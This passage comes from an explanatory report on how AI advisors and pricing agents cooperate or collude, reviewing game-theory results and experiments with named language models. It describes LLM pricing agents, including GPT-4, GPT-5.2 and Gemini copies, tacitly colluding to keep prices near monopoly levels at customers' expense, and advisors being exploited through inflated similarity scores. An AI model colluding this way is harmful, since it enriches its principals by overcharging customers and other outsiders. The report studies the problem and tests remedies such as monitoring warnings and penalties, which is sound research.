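If both banks withhold, each gets 0. A bank considering sharing can expect 2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1, so mutual withholding is an equilibrium only if *b* is at most 1/3. Above that score, mutual sharing is the only equilibrium. In any game of this type, the threshold is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player. The threshold is 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma introduced at the start, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2.

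The threshold of 1/3 applies to *b*, which is not the share of decisions on which two players agree. Two people who toss coins agree half the time, although neither toss is evidence of the other. Suppose a score *s* is the probability that the banks act alike. Then q_S = *s* and q_W = 1 − *s*, so sharing requires 2*s* − 1 > 1/3, or *s* > 2/3. An advisor that mistook an agreement rate of 50% for *b* would share when it should withhold.

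The concept applies only when both sides face the same choice, which a buyer and a seller do not. Some games have no similarity equilibrium for any score strictly between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues construct an example that resembles rock-paper-scissors. A causal theorist would reject the concept altogether because it relies on a mere correlation as a reason to cooperate.

### Agents that see a single number

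*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how similarity can support cooperation without evidential reasoning. Each party submits a program to act for it, and before acting, each program receives a single number measuring how different the two programs are. A party that submits a different program changes the number its opponent's program receives, so even a causal decision theorist would take into account how this choice affects the opponent.

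In their example, as before, a party that cooperates loses 1 and the other party gains 3. Each party chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

Suppose one party tries to cheat by lowering its threshold by a small amount *d*. Its program now defects with probability 2*d*, because its threshold is lower by *d* and the number it receives is higher by *d*. This raises the party's payoff by 2*d*. But the opponent's program also receives a higher number and defects with probability *d*, which lowers the party's payoff by 3*d*. The party loses *d* overall, so mutual cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If cooperating benefited the other player by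 less than twice what the cooperator gives up, the party would gain by lowering its threshold.

The main theorem is more general. Any outcome can be a Nash equilibrium under some measure of difference, provided each party gets at least as much as it could against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with programs that play their part in the outcome if the measure returns 0 and punish the opponent if it returns 1. The measure returns 0 only if both parties have submitted the prescribed programs, so a single yes-or-no signal is enough.

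The theorem also covers unequal outcomes. If a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, then in one equilibrium one party always cooperates and the other does so only two-thirds of the time. With a more natural measure of similarity, under which two copies count as at least as similar as any other pair, the best equilibrium in games like the prisoner's dilemma is unique and treats both parties equally.

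Programs may still fail to find these cooperative equilibria. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained randomly initialized programs to respond as well as possible to each other, the programs generally ended up defecting. Programs that had first learned to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation. Rivals would also need a similarity score that neither could fake, because cheating fails only if it makes the two programs look less similar.

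### How models respond to similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma with a theoretical threshold of 50%. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. This percentage ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, with ten replies at each step. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, a 2024 model, defected essentially every time.

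| Model | Response to the score |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Defected at every score |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperated most, in 70% of replies, at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed the two actions at every score and cooperated slightly more as it rose |

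The models' written reasoning reproduces much of the philosophical dispute. At a score of 100%, GPT-5.4 mini wrote that defection was better against either move, so both players would defect. Gemini and Qwen explicitly calculated the 50% threshold. Claude Haiku used each approach in some replies. In one reply at 80%, it calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperation and 1.4 for defection, which assumes that an opponent who doesn't act alike does the opposite. That assumption puts the threshold at 75%, so differences in interpretation may explain why some models switched later than the theory predicts. In another reply, at 100%, the conclusion was that identical reasoners would both see that defection is better.

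Most of the evidence suggests that the models that cooperated did so out of self-interest. Their reasoning mostly lacked arguments about the players' combined welfare. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's switch to cooperation became sharp and moved to 50%. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20% and then 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated from scores of 10–30% upwards. They also cite Anthropic's finding, from evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favorably. If that trend continues, advisors may cooperate more with similar models as they become more capable.

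The responses were less reliable when the wording changed. A score of 20% "different" means the same as 80% "similar", but when the score was given as a difference, Claude Haiku always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable. In a three-player game, where the theoretical threshold was still 50%, only Gemini cooperated at high rates.

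In one test, some models responded to the score even though they were told in the prompt that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which are unrelated to how an opponent makes decisions. Gemini and Claude Haiku treated it much like any other score. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of replies, respectively, when it reached 100%.

This lets an opponent exploit a client whose advisor trusts such scores. If that advisor cooperates with an opponent using GPT-5.4 mini, its client gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while the opponent gets 3. A party could therefore gain by exaggerating how similar its advisor is to its rival's.

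When similarity scores came from real comparisons between models, whether the models cooperated depended largely on which test was used. Kundu and colleagues calculated scores for pairs of five models from their answers to 150 questions on each of four tests, then had the models play the game with those scores. On a scale where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation 2, the average payoff was 1.73 with scores from a test of moral choices and 1.71 with scores from a personality test. It was 1.43 with questions about decision theory, which seem more relevant, and 1.02 with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the models often disagreed.

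### Telling a model that it faces itself

A client may know only that the rival uses the same product. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested how models respond to such information in a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point a model contributed lowered its own total by 0.2 points and raised the other's by 0.8.

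In the first experiment, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the same model. When both models were told to maximise their own payoff, the false description raised average contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points per round. When both were told to put collective welfare first, it lowered average contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

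The researchers are uncertain why, because the models rarely discussed playing against themselves. They suggest that models told to serve the common good may have become wary of defection. Selfish models may have seen a reason to cooperate with an opponent that thinks as they do, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

The effect was smaller when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models whom they were playing and no longer asked for their reasoning. Most changes were then below 1 point, and among the selfish pairs two models contributed slightly more and two slightly less. In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played together. This time, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 told to serve the common good contributed up to about 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing copies of themselves. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.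 An advisor can therefore behave differently when a rival uses the same product, but the client cannot easily predict in which direction.

One reason may be that a shared name doesn't reliably show that two models will make the same decisions. Za and colleagues tested the effects of shared identity and correlated decisions separately, in a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger as with another instance of themselves when both partners' decisions were equally correlated with their own. Their apparent loyalty to their own kind came from expecting similar behaviour. Choosing an advisor from another company would not prevent such cooperation if the two advisors expected each other to decide alike.

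Models may also infer the similarity themselves. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, found that model agents planning optimally in simple social dilemmas consistently settled on cooperation. Their explanation is that such an agent does not know in advance how it will decide, so it predicts its own actions together with everyone else's. If it infers that its partner behaves similarly, its own leaning toward cooperation is evidence that the partner will cooperate. They call the stable outcome an embedded equilibrium and propose it as a replacement for the Nash equilibrium. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents inferred similarity from earlier interactions. That may be why they cooperated, while models in a single game with no information about similarity defected.

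The choice of model greatly affects cooperation even without such inferences. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI's models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. If two banks share an advisor, an update from its developer could therefore move them from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, or the reverse.

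### Providers with clients on both sides

In Shaki and colleagues' theory, a provider's market share has much the same role as the similarity score. Suppose many pairs of banks face the choice about fraud warnings, and a provider that maximises its clients' total payoff advises a share *p* of the banks on each side. If it tells one more client to share, that client loses 1 and the bank it is paired with gains 3. The other bank is also the provider's client with probability *p*, so the provider's total changes by

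3p − 1

on average. A provider with more than a third of the market therefore recommends sharing, and a smaller one recommends withholding.

With market shares of 90% and 10%, the small provider's clients do better than the large provider's, as in the earlier example, so a bank would gain by switching to the small provider. With shares of 60% and 40%, both providers recommend sharing and every bank gets 2. With five providers of 20% each, no bank shares and every bank gets 0. In this game, the banks do better with a concentrated market for advice than with many independent providers.

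Market share does not have such a simple effect in general. Shaki and colleagues describe a ten-player game in which a prize of 100 goes to the players who pick an option chosen by exactly four players. One provider advises five players, another advises four, and a third advises one. The provider with four clients can send them all to the same option, and they average 12.25 each. The provider with five clients can't do this without exceeding four, and its clients average about 10. The third provider's client gets nothing.

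These results concern a single round. For repeated interactions, Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem, showing that providers who care enough about the future can sustain, at least approximately, any achievable outcome that gives each provider more than the others could limit it to. They keep to the outcome because they can punish a provider that deviates.

It is hard to tell which provider to punish, because each provider learns what banks did but not who advised them. If 1% too many banks withhold their warnings, any provider with clients among them might be responsible.

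The proof solves this by putting one provider at a time under review. At random moments, the provider under review tests the others by giving all its clients on one side the same instruction. If another provider cheats during a test, the total departure from the agreed behaviour is larger than the reviewed provider could have caused alone. This clears the reviewed provider, and the review moves to the next one. A provider that cheats during its own review causes departures too often, and the others then punish it.

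Five small providers could therefore sustain the sharing that none of them would recommend in a single round. Splitting up the market for advice removes one incentive to cooperate but does not make cooperation impossible. The theorem does not imply that providers will cooperate, since it allows many poor outcomes as well as good ones. It also assumes that the providers know one another's market shares.

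### Contracts and mediators

Rivals can also cooperate through an explicit arrangement, which doesn't require similar advisors. In the banks' game, a contract could require a bank that withholds while its rival shares to pay the rival $2 million. Each bank would then earn more by sharing, whatever its rival does. If the rival shares, sharing earns $2 million and withholding earns $1 million (3 − 2). If the rival withholds, sharing earns $1 million (−1 + 2) and withholding earns nothing.

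A mediator could offer to decide for any bank that delegates its choice. If both banks delegated, the mediator would share for both, and each would get 2. If only one delegated, the mediator would withhold for that bank, so a rival that also withheld would get 0.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements with repeated play and with reputation systems, in which players change partners but can see a new partner's record. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the more successful models.

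| | All six models equally common | After users moved to successful models |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, including partners' earlier partners** | 0.23 | not tested |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | not tested |
| **Repeated play** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

At first, contracts did better than mediators, mainly because of the weaker models. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model did not consistently delegate to the winning mediator, but players accepted the winning contract more often, which made the right move easier to see. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. The difference disappeared once users had moved away from the weaker models.

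Some models gained more from contracts than others. Contracts involve payments, so a player can earn more than it would from ordinary mutual cooperation. The version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, compared with 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.45 for GPT-4o. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sometimes overly nice. A party whose advisor negotiates contracts badly may therefore gain much less than its rival.

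Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores from the moral and personality tests between contracts and mediators, because using the scores recovered about 72% of the possible gain. That ranking overstates how well the scores work, since the 72% comes only from the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which the models in *CoopEval* did best.

Rivals may also be unable to meet the conditions each method requires. A contract needs someone who can enforce its payments, and a mediator needs both sides' trust. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators and sufficiently long repeated play can all support cooperation among selfish players, but universal defection remains an equilibrium.

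### Who loses when opponents cooperate

The banks' customers benefit when the banks share fraud warnings. But two banks deciding whether to keep overdraft fees high could face the same payoffs. Suppose a high fee costs a bank $1 million in lost business and brings its rival $3 million, because some customers move there and the rival has less reason to cut its own fee. Every argument for sharing warnings then also supports high fees, and the customers pay for the banks' gains.

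The payoff table lists only the players' payoffs, so an advisor that maximises its client's payoff has no reason to distinguish between cooperation that harms outsiders and cooperation that helps them. Kundu and colleagues and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could help agents collude at other people's expense. A government loses when bidders for a contract stop undercutting each other, and workers lose when employers stop competing for them. Investors rely on an auditor to challenge the company it audits, so they could lose if the two sides' advisors learned not to challenge each other. By contrast, when two fishing fleets agree to catch less, people outside the agreement may also gain.

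Some of these outsiders would benefit if rivals used advisors that do not expect each other to decide alike. Customers would do best on overdraft fees if both banks used an advisor that defected at every similarity score, as GPT-5.4 mini did in the prisoner's dilemma. But the same advisor would leave both banks and their customers without the fraud warnings.

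## Price setting by copies of one model

Two banks can keep their overdraft fees high even if their advisors have nothing in common, because they set those fees repeatedly. If one bank cuts its fee, it gains customers until the other cuts its fee too, and then both earn less than before. A bank that expects this may decide not to cut its fee. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

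### When a price cut pays

Each firm earns π_C per period if both keep the high price, and π_N if both charge the competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. A firm that undercuts its rival earns π_D in that period, where π_D > π_C > π_N.

The simplest punishment is permanent. After any price cut, both firms charge the competitive price forever. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use this version as the theoretical benchmark for their experiments. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value to a firm today of a dollar it will earn one period later. Keeping the high price is worth π_C/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting is worth π_D now and δπ_N/(1 − δ) from all later periods. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good if

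δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N)

A larger immediate gain from undercutting raises this threshold, and a larger drop in later profits lowers it. The condition shows only that high prices can last, because charging the competitive price in every period is always an equilibrium too.

### The standard test market

Most experiments on pricing algorithms use a simulated market from a 2020 paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make, and both set their prices at the same time in every period. The share of potential customers who buy from firm *i* is

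q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 2 represents the products' quality. The 0.25 measures how different they seem to customers. If it were smaller, more customers would switch products for a small saving. The final 1 accounts for people who buy neither product.

Garra (2026) derives the two benchmark prices in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. If each firm maximises its own profit, both charge p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q), or about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2q), or about 1.93. The monopolist charges more because it keeps a customer who switches from one product to the other.

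With 100 potential customers, each firm earns 22.29 per period at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. If one firm charges the monopoly price, the other does best by charging about 1.66, which earns it about 41.2. The patience condition is then

δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.75) / (41.2 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39

Almost any firm that changes its prices weekly or daily is more patient than this. The punishment need not be permanent either. A firm gains about 7.4 once by undercutting and loses about 11.5 in a single period of competitive prices, so one such period is enough to deter undercutting if δ is at least 0.65. Impatience therefore rarely prevents collusion. The bigger obstacle is that the firms can communicate only through their prices, which makes it hard for each to come to expect the other's response.

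The collusion index is the share of the profit gap between competition and monopoly that the firms capture:

Δ = (average profit − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29)

Average profits of 28 per firm, for example, give an index of 0.5. Some studies apply the same scale to prices, and the result is called the price index here. The two indexes can differ considerably, because firms that charge more than the monopoly price have a price index above 1 but earn less than the maximum profit.

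### Simple learning algorithms

Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated value of each price in each situation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe and repeat the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). Each firm's algorithm chooses among 15 prices and stores both firms' prices from the previous period, so its table covers 225 situations. It starts by choosing prices at random and does so less often as it learns. The discount factor is 0.95.

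The algorithms reached a collusion index of about 0.85 without any instruction to collude. Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price too, and both soon returned to their earlier prices. The researchers interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment that the algorithms had learned by themselves.

Running the same algorithm was not enough to produce this result. When the researchers paired algorithms that had learned in separate runs, the index fell to about 0.20 and took tens of thousands of periods to partly recover. The original learning takes even longer. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their pairs for two million periods, or more than 200 years at one price change an hour.

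### Language models in the same market

Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the market for 300 periods per run. In every period, each agent received its firm's costs, its own sales and profits, both firms' prices for up to the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written to itself the period before. Each agent's instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not include the demand formula, mention collusion or say that the competitor was a copy.

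The researchers compared two wordings of the prompt, with 21 runs each. The cautious wording warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The exploratory wording encouraged risky experiments and stated that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level with both wordings. With the cautious wording, profits were close to the monopoly level and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. With the exploratory wording, the average price was 1.69, the average profit was 28.6, and the collusion index was 0.55.

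The exploratory wording seems to have changed which considerations the model focused on. It did not teach the model anything about demand, since agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials when Fish and colleagues asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. Two firms could therefore end up with near-monopoly prices because of a harmless-looking sentence in their instructions.

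Asking the agents to prefer earlier profits over later ones barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 instead of 1.689. This is not very surprising, since a firm with a mild preference for early profits would still be well above the threshold of 0.39.

When one firm used the cautious wording and the other used the exploratory wording, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the exploratory wording charged less and earned more than its rival. Firms whose copies have different instructions can therefore gain unequally from high prices.

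Fish and colleagues found a similar effect, at the seller's expense, in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Two copies of GPT-4 each earned 11.5% of the item's value per round when told in the prompt that lower winning bids mean higher profits, compared with 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

### Stated fear of price wars

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. Agents given the cautious wording wrote about 60% of these 221.

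Fish and colleagues tested whether an agent's notes affect the prices it sets, since what a model writes may have little to do with how it acts. They returned to an early period of a completed run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. The researchers also erased some of the agent's other notes in both tests, but that alone can't explain effects in opposite directions.

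The concern about price wars therefore has a modest influence, and it appears explicitly in fewer than 0.3% of the sentences. The inserted sentence had a smaller effect with the cautious wording (0.020, compared with 0.058), perhaps because agents given that wording were already avoiding price wars without writing about them.

### Results for newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the cautious wording. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, which gives a collusion index of 0.43. Profits were lower than GPT-4's near-monopoly profits but still far above the competitive level.

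Keppo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 in a similar market. Two copies told to maximise profit over a long horizon charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two copies told to consider only the short term charged about the competitive price. The patience condition predicts this difference. The main findings also held for GPT-5-mini, a more capable commercial model, which was sensitive to prompts telling it to avoid collusion.

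Prices were also closer to the competitive level when there were more firms. With three patient copies of DeepSeek-R1, prices were 36% above that level, although they took longer to settle. With four copies they were 11% above it, and with five they were 3% above. Collusion usually becomes harder as the number of firms grows, because a firm that undercuts several rivals can take customers from all of them.

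The information the copies receive may matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Copies that saw both firms' full price histories and chose a price every period kept prices high, and buyers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. When copies of the same model instead saw a summary of their own results and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 or 50 periods, prices ended up close to the competitive level and buyers received 95% of the gains.

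Bichler and colleagues tested these differences one at a time in the standard test market. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price had no effect. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, and so did summarising the history. Each condition had only five runs, and the results varied widely between them. Still, the effect of hiding the rival's price is plausible, because a firm that can't see that price can't easily tell whether the rival has undercut it.

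Bichler and colleagues also ran some larger markets once each. Four copies of Gemini 3 Flash that saw the full histories all charged the highest allowed price from period 74 onward, so the decline that Keppo and colleagues found with more firms does not always occur. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra alternated between restoring a high price and undercutting it, and split the profit almost evenly.

Firms that refine their prompts may also strengthen collusion without intending to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with ordinary prompts charged high prices on average, but their prices fluctuated from period to period. Agents with automatically improved prompts kept prices high more steadily, and continued to do so in markets with different demand.

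### Strategy or poor exploration

An algorithm that has rarely tried low prices may charge a high one because it has not learned that undercutting is profitable, so high prices alone do not prove that a firm would punish a rival for cutting them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite experiments by Asker and colleagues with Q-learning algorithms that gave no weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment could not affect their prices. Prices fell to the competitive level once the algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they had not chosen, which showed that the earlier high prices had come from incomplete learning.

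Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for the same gap in Calvano and colleagues' market. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms, which reached an average price index of 0.67, and then switched learning off. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, just as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the researchers also calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each rival. These sequences, which the algorithms had not found, raised profits by 17.5% on average.

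The apparent punishment also followed price increases. When the researchers forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival, the rival still responded by cutting its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so their return after a price cut is little evidence that the algorithms were punishing the cut.

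A rule that reacts to every change could still deter price cuts, and Calvano and colleagues had themselves reported that only about half of their runs reached an equilibrium. The 17.5% gain is the more serious problem for their interpretation, because it means a cleverer competitor could profitably undercut most of these algorithms.

For language models, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a direct test. They copy a market in the middle of a run, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare its rival's next price with the price in the original. Both versions use the same random seeds, so differences come almost entirely from the cut. The test has two parts:

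- **The response** must be larger than that of a firm that only maximises its current profit. In the standard market, such a firm already follows a price cut of 1 with a cut of 0.29 to 0.44.
- **The cut** must not pay for the firm that makes it.

The first part casts doubt on some of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues found that when a competitor's price had been lower by 1, GPT-4's next price was lower by 0.10 with the cautious wording and by 0.02 with the exploratory one, which they considered consistent with punishment. The two studies measured responses differently, but by Tran and Yu's standard, a firm that wasn't trying to punish competitors would have reacted more strongly.

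Tran and Yu also multiplied all amounts of money by ten. This changes no firm's incentives, so the price index of an agent that prices strategically should stay the same. The index of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 1.86 to 0.98, and the model barely responded to price cuts. Its high prices seem to have come from a tendency to choose certain numbers.

Of nine models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 met the standard for punishing a rival's price cut. It matched the cut almost exactly, lowering its own price by 1.01 for every 1 the rival cut, and the rival did not clearly profit from the cut. But only two of GPT-5.2's eight runs looked like a cartel. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

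Further training can produce the same high profits whether or not the models punish cheating. Tran and Yu trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding profitable prices. When it trained against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its costs and ignore its rival, and its price ended up near the competitive level. Copies never cheat systematically during such training, so the model doesn't learn to respond to cheating.

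When the model trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. When it trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match price cuts. Each version captured about 96% of the profit gap when paired with a copy of itself. Only the second version made price cuts unprofitable, in four of nine training runs.

Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever causes them, so regulators should look at the prices. The cause still affects what happens when one firm changes its advisor. If its rivals charge high prices out of habit, the firm can undercut them and keep the gain, and customers benefit immediately. If its rivals punish price cuts, the firm loses money and may go back to the high price.

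### People who receive pricing advice

In all these experiments, the models set the prices themselves. *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) tested how people who make the final decision respond to algorithmic advice.

In the first experiment, 107 people set prices between 10 and 100 over ten rounds, in new groups of three each round. The person with the lowest price earned that amount and the others earned nothing, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to charge 10. Some participants had no advice, and the others received recommendations that averaged 55. Of those who received advice, some knew that all three competitors saw the same number, while others each received their own.

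Individual advice raised starting prices by about 7 from a baseline of about 31, an effect of borderline statistical significance. Shared advice did not raise them. The inflated recommendations did not keep prices up for long. Prices fell toward about 20 with individual advice and 17 with shared advice, but stayed at around 33 without advice, partly because a few people kept setting very high prices in the hope that others would follow.

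In an exploratory analysis, people abandoned shared advice faster than individual advice. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that a shared recommendation makes undercutting easier because everyone knows what their competitors have just read. A participant who sees a recommendation of 55 can set a price of 54. Sharing an advisor may have helped customers in this case.

The second experiment used a market in which firms compete on output instead of price, which generally makes collusion less likely. In each of 25 rounds, 129 people in fixed groups of three chose how much to produce. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. After a random first round, the unbiased algorithm recommended the most profitable response to what the competitors had just produced, plus some random variation. In the shared version, everyone received the average of the group's three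 recommendations. The biased algorithm gave individual recommendations 8.25 units lower, which is the difference between a firm's equilibrium output and its one-third share of monopoly output.

The table gives Rebholz and colleagues' estimates for the final round, with the market price that each output implies.

| | Output per person | Profit per person | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 27.6 | 435 | 17 |
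| **Shared, unbiased** | 27.4 | 448 | 18 |
| **Individual, unbiased** | 24.9 | 591 | 25 |
| **Individual, biased** | 21.5 | 701 | 36 |
| *Equilibrium* | *24.75* | *613* | *26* |
| *Joint monopoly* | *16.5* | *817* | *51* |

Participants who received biased advice reached a collusion index of about 0.43, although they could not communicate and did not know about the bias. They produced significantly less than participants in every other group. Their profits were clearly higher than those of participants who received no advice or shared advice, but there was weaker evidence of a difference from those who received individual unbiased advice.

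Even the unbiased individual advice left buyers worse off than no advice. People without advice produced more than was in their own interest, which kept the price at about 17. Accurate advice corrected this mistake and raised the price to about 25 without collusion.

Rebholz and colleagues did not test what happens in the second market when competitors all follow the same inflated recommendation. The word "individualized" may also have made the advice seem better. But copies of a language model resemble the biased algorithm if they consistently recommend prices above the competitive level, and firms that give them different data will receive individual recommendations.

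### Attempts to bring prices down

Garra tested three ways to reduce collusion among copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, using Fish and colleagues' market and both of their prompts. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty, which reduced each firm's profit by

probability of detection × accumulated overcharge

The probability rose with the average market price. The agents had no access to the formula and observed only their reduced profits. The third measure added a seller that chose random prices around the original competitive price of 1.47.

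The table shows the price index for the last 50 periods, averaged over seven runs. A negative number means prices were below the competitive level.

| | Cautious wording | Exploratory wording |
|---|---|---|
| **No measure** | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| **Warning** | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| **Penalty** | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| **Additional seller** | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the cautious wording, the warning cut the index by more than half, but prices were still above the competitive level in six of seven runs. With the penalty, prices were above that level in three runs, and the average price was only about 2% above it. Garra searched the agents' notes for signs that they had noticed the penalty and found none that were clear. The agents apparently just learned that high prices earned less.

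Adding a third seller had the largest effect, even though that seller did not try to undercut the others. A third firm would lower the competitive price anyway, so Garra compared the results with a new benchmark of about 1.38. Prices still fell below it in every run. But adding a real firm to a market is much harder than adding a sentence to a prompt, and prices below the competitive level may drive firms out of the market.

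Seven runs with one model are too few to rank the measures with confidence. The penalty would also be harder to apply in practice, because Garra could calculate the competitive price from the demand formula, but a regulator would have to estimate it. If the estimate were too low, the regulator would penalize firms for competing normally.

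## Price setting when the firms use different models

Most experiments on AI pricing use homogeneous markets, in which every firm runs the same model. But real competitors may buy their pricing tools from different companies. Two neighbouring hardware shops form a mixed market if one shop's tool runs on Gemini and the other's runs on a GPT model.

Mixing models could lower prices by making tacit collusion harder. Firms that collude tacitly must settle on a common high price and predict one another's responses, which may be easier when they use copies of the same model, because the copies reason alike. Mixing could instead raise prices if some models tend to charge high prices and others follow their rivals, because a few high-priced firms could then pull up prices in a market that would otherwise have been competitive.

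### Four models in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested these predictions with four inexpensive models at their lowest reasoning settings: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each agent received the last 20 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and short notes it had written to itself. The prompt was a shortened version of one that Fish and colleagues used.

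The market was the standard test market with four firms instead of two, which lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Each firm has a strong incentive to undercut the others. If three firms charge the monopoly price and the fourth charges 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while each of the other firms' profits falls to 0.08, about what it would earn under competition.

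Lee ran 11 kinds of market, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if at most five of those periods contained a price change of more than half a cent. The buyers' index measures how much buyers gain from their purchases after paying for them. It is 1 at the competitive price and 0 at the monopoly price.

| Models | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs | Buyers' index |
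|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | 0.21 |
| **Four Gemini** | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | −0.19 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | 0.76 |
| **Four GPT** | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | −0.11 |
| **Gemini and Claude** | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | −0.01 |
| **Gemini and DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 0.32 |
| **Gemini and GPT** | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | 0.15 |
| **Claude and DeepSeek** | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | 0.69 |
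| **Claude and GPT** | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.85 |
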